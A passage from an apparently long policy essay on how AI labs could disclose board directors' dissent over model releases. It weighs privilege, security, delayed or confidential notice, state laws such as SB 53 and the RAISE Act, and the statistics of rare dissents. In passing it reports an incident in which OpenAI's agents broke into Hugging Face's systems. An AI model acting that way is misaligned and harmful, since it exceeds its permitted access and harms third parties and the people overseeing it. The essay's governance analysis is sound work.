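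Legal privilege, which keeps a client's confidential communications with its lawyers out of court, creates a narrower problem. The banker's view of the copyright lawsuit probably repeats what the company's lawyers told the board. Publishing it could forfeit the privilege for that advice and perhaps for other advice on the same subject. The engineer's reason depends on the dates of the tests, and privilege doesn't protect facts like those. A rule that covered only safety reasons would avoid much of this problem. The banker's entry would then read only "opposed for reasons unrelated to safety".

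Publishing the engineer's full reason might also help an attacker, for example if she named a safeguard that the testers had got around. Labs could handle this by following the rules for published safety documents in California's AI safety law, SB 53. A developer may black out material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to AGORA's archive copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The developer must describe and justify what it removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years.

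The company might black out whatever embarrassed it. Giving the dissenter a veto over the shortened wording would reduce this risk. An attacker would learn very little from a statement such as "One director thought that outside testers had too little time to examine the model's hacking abilities."

### Waiting before publication

Delaying disclosure would solve some of these problems but barely reduce others. After two years, the engineer's statement would hardly affect the share price, and the company would probably have replaced the safeguard she criticised. Readers could also check whether anyone had since found the hacking abilities she thought the testers might have missed.

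But by the time a lab published a dissent two years later, few customers would still be using the model, so people could only learn from it about the directors and the company's habits.

Delaying disclosure also does little to prevent guarded discussion, which occurred at the Federal Reserve despite its five-year delay. It doesn't rule out lawsuits either, because the harm might happen after the statement becomes public.

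A lab that delays publishing dissents could shorten the delay when something goes wrong. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control of a model that injures someone, and the lab could publish any dissents about that model at the same time. The public would get the information when it mattered most, but directors would know that an accident would expose their votes just as people were looking for someone to blame. Some might vote no to protect themselves, which would make dissent less informative.

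### Confidential notice

A confidential notice avoids the market reaction and most of the security risk, and it can arrive before the release. Its value depends almost entirely on who receives it.

At OpenAI, the natural recipient is California's attorney general. The company's memorandum with that office already requires senior managers of the business to be available to meet with it every quarter. The office also meets twice a year with some of the Foundation's directors, who come from its Mission and Strategy Committee, not the SSC. If the office were notified of a five-to-two vote, its staff would know what to ask about and whom to ask.

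Lawyers in an attorney general's office might not know what to do with the answer, because they can't easily judge whether four days of testing was enough. The memorandum lets the office hire experts at OpenAI's expense, but only to review certain major changes that require 21 days' notice, such as a change of control. These don't include model releases. Extending that right to contested releases would make a notice much more useful.

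Notifying a government office could also discourage dissent. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that the California attorney general's office has been investigating the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. A director would know that her no vote was going to the people investigating her company and that her colleagues might see it as a complaint to the authorities, so she might decide not to cast it. But Chinese dissents got much of their force from the certainty that somebody would follow up.

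Anthropic could send the notice to the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. They already receive the executives' decision on each Risk Report together with the staff's criticism of it, so adding a director's objection would be a small change. They also appoint most of the directors, so they could protect a dissenter the chief executive wanted to remove. But this would work only if the trustees were willing to act. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that selecting them was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

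The public could not tell whether the recipient had read the notice. A yearly count of dissents, without names, would help a little. SB 53 already requires California's attorney general to publish anonymised information each year, starting in 2027, about safety reports from lab employees. Dissents would be much harder to anonymise, because if the office reported only one for the whole industry, journalists would soon be guessing whose it was.

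Concerns can also leak despite confidentiality, with or without a formal notice. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources who thought that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Such reports show that people inside the labs are worried, but not whether any director shares the worry or has voted on it. A regulator who received a formal notice would at least know who dissented and why.

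### A departing director's statement

The engineer's resignation statement would come six months after the release, and only because she had decided to leave. If she stayed to argue about the next model, the public would never hear from her. Under this design, the public learns nothing about directors who stay because they think they can do more good inside, and these may well be the ones outsiders most want to hear from.

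A lab could voluntarily go further than Item 5.02 requires, by promising to publish any departing director's statement in full.

Such a statement is one person's account, and that person may hold a grudge. After Toner and McCauley's 2024 article in *The Economist*, two of OpenAI's new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replied there. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* reports that they cited the law firm WilmerHale's review as rejecting the idea that a safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. Readers were better off with two conflicting accounts than with none, but they couldn't check either against the full review. A statement would be more persuasive if an earlier recorded vote supported it.

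Contracts can prevent people from speaking at all. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had given up his equity so that the company's exit agreement wouldn't bind him. Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, but that the provision "should never have been something we had in any documents". A company could try to impose a similar agreement on a director who owned shares. A lab would give up very little by promising directors that they will never have to sign one.

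Eckstein and Granov want the SEC to punish misleading resignation filings more severely, and want the law to specify when a director may resign in protest without breaching her duties. They also note that a company can sue a director for defamation if she makes accusations in bad faith. This addresses the worry that directors will use public dissent to settle scores, but an honest director may be unable to afford a long lawsuit over whether her statement was true. Clearer rules on resignation would probably encourage more directors to speak, but emphasizing defamation more would probably discourage some of them.

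### Which existing rules could carry it

None of the main rules on advanced AI currently requires a lab to disclose how its directors voted, but several could with minor changes.

SB 53 places its fullest duties on companies that train very large models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must publish a safety framework describing, among other things, its "internal governance practices" and how it reviews risk assessments when deciding to release a model. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee found in its analysis that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures. A company could apparently comply by describing its board's role in general terms.

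SB 53 requires companies to give employees who work on serious risks an anonymous way to report dangers internally. The company must share each report with its directors at least every quarter, except with any director the report accuses. But the law doesn't require the directors to tell anyone what they concluded from the reports. Its special whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents, so an outside director would not normally qualify.

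A lab could use SB 53 to make a voluntary promise binding. If the lab promised in its framework to publish the vote tally on every major release, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million each time it failed to do so. If removing the promise later counted as a material change, the lab would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

However, this gives labs a good reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI did something similar in May 2026, when it published a separate framework for SB 53 and the EU's code of practice that was narrower than its existing Preparedness Framework.

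SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A lab that announced a unanimous vote after a five-to-two split could be breaking the law, unless it had made an honest and reasonable mistake. Saying only that the board approved the release would be true and probably legal.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is more promising. The governance wording in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* is nearly the same as California's, although it requires companies to describe their practices "in detail". Unlike California's law, it also lets a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's authority as broad. The office may consider extra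 reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency.

The act's examples include information about past incidents and copies of safety frameworks. The list isn't exhaustive, so regulators could try a disclosure rule without waiting for the legislature, though a lab could argue that directors' votes are too different from the examples. If regulators doubted their authority, they could recommend a change to the act in the yearly report the office must produce from 2028.

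The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers boards in more detail than either state law does. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to give somebody, such as a board committee or an independent body, responsibility for overseeing the most serious risks. They also commit to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their riskiest models, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. Companies don't have to report how their directors voted, but they could easily include a dissent, which would amount to confidential notice.

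OpenAI could disclose dissent most simply through its undertakings to the attorneys general. Its business must publish a report at least once a year on progress toward its mission, and the first was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain wants that report to cover the SSC's decisions, and the memorandum would not prevent OpenAI from including the votes. OpenAI must also give California's attorney general advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, and give the Delaware Department of Justice advance notice of significant changes in governance. Neither notice requirement covers how the committee has used its existing powers or applies to other labs.

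After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI urged California Governor Newsom to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, which criticizes the company's own reforms for remaining voluntary. If the state required audits, the auditors could also examine board records.

### Too few dissents to test

Suppose that five labs each hold eight board meetings a year and that their directors dissent at the Chinese rate, at 0.6% of meetings:

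5 × 8 × 0.006 = 0.24 meetings with a dissent per year

That is about one dissent every four years for the whole industry. At that rate, the chance of seeing none would be 38% over four years and 9% over ten. The Chinese rate also covers every subject that boards vote on, most of them financial, so dissents about safety could be rarer.

Researchers could not use so few cases to find out whether dissent predicts trouble. Imagine that it predicts serious incidents at AI labs as well as it predicted sanctions in China, where the yearly rates were about 18% with a dissent and 7% without. If researchers already knew the 7% rate exactly and wanted an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, they would need roughly

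[(1.96 × √(0.07 × 0.93) + 0.84 × √(0.18 × 0.82)) ÷ (0.18 − 0.07)]² ≈ 56 dissents

| Assumed share of meetings with a dissent | Such meetings per year at five labs | Years needed to reach 56 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6%, as in China | 0.24 | 233 |
| 6%, ten times the Chinese rate | 2.4 | 23 |
| 67%, as at the Bank of England | 27 | 2 |

Even the middle row is discouraging, because the labs and their models will change over 23 years. The hope of soon having a tested warning signal is therefore not a good reason for disclosure.

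This objection is stronger against publishing tallies than against publishing reasons. A tally of five to two is useful mainly if people know what such splits usually mean, and they would have almost no earlier splits to compare it with. Readers can learn from the engineer's statement that the testers had four days without comparing it to earlier statements.

### Records of what directors asked for

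Boards show disagreement in other ways much more often than by voting against a proposal. In the Israeli minutes, directors asked for more information, took an initiative or declined to follow the chief executive at 63% of meetings. At that rate, about 25 of the same 40 meetings a year would include at least one of these actions, roughly a hundred times as many as would include a dissent. Kolter's testimony suggests a similar pattern at OpenAI, with two formal requests for delay and many requests for information.

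Changes to a proposal are probably the most informative of these records. If a board approved a release only after adding two weeks of testing, the change shows that somebody's concern affected the outcome, even if the final vote was unanimous. Such a change is also hard to fake, because the company has to delay the release.

Requests for information are easier to inflate. A director can ask for another analysis just to look diligent, and executives can supply a long document that nobody reads. Recording whether the answer arrived before the vote would help. For the release in the example, a lab might publish that directors received the test results three days before they voted, asked for two further analyses and got one of them in time. Most readers would learn more from this than from the tally. Even if the vote had been unanimous, the entry would show that the board was in a hurry.

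Directors' questions in the meeting are the least suitable for publication, because directors might then ask fewer, as newer members of the Federal Reserve's committee did. Publishing the number of questions without names would be less harmful, but readers would learn little from it.

The company would produce all of these records and decide what counted as a request or a change. An outside assessor could check them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's protocols for the assessors cover discussions with employees, how disputes are resolved and the timing of publication. A lab could let assessors interview its directors individually on similar terms and publish a summary of any disagreement without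 naming anyone. A director might tell an assessor about a doubt she would never put in the minutes, but on a board of seven her colleagues could probably work out who had raised it.
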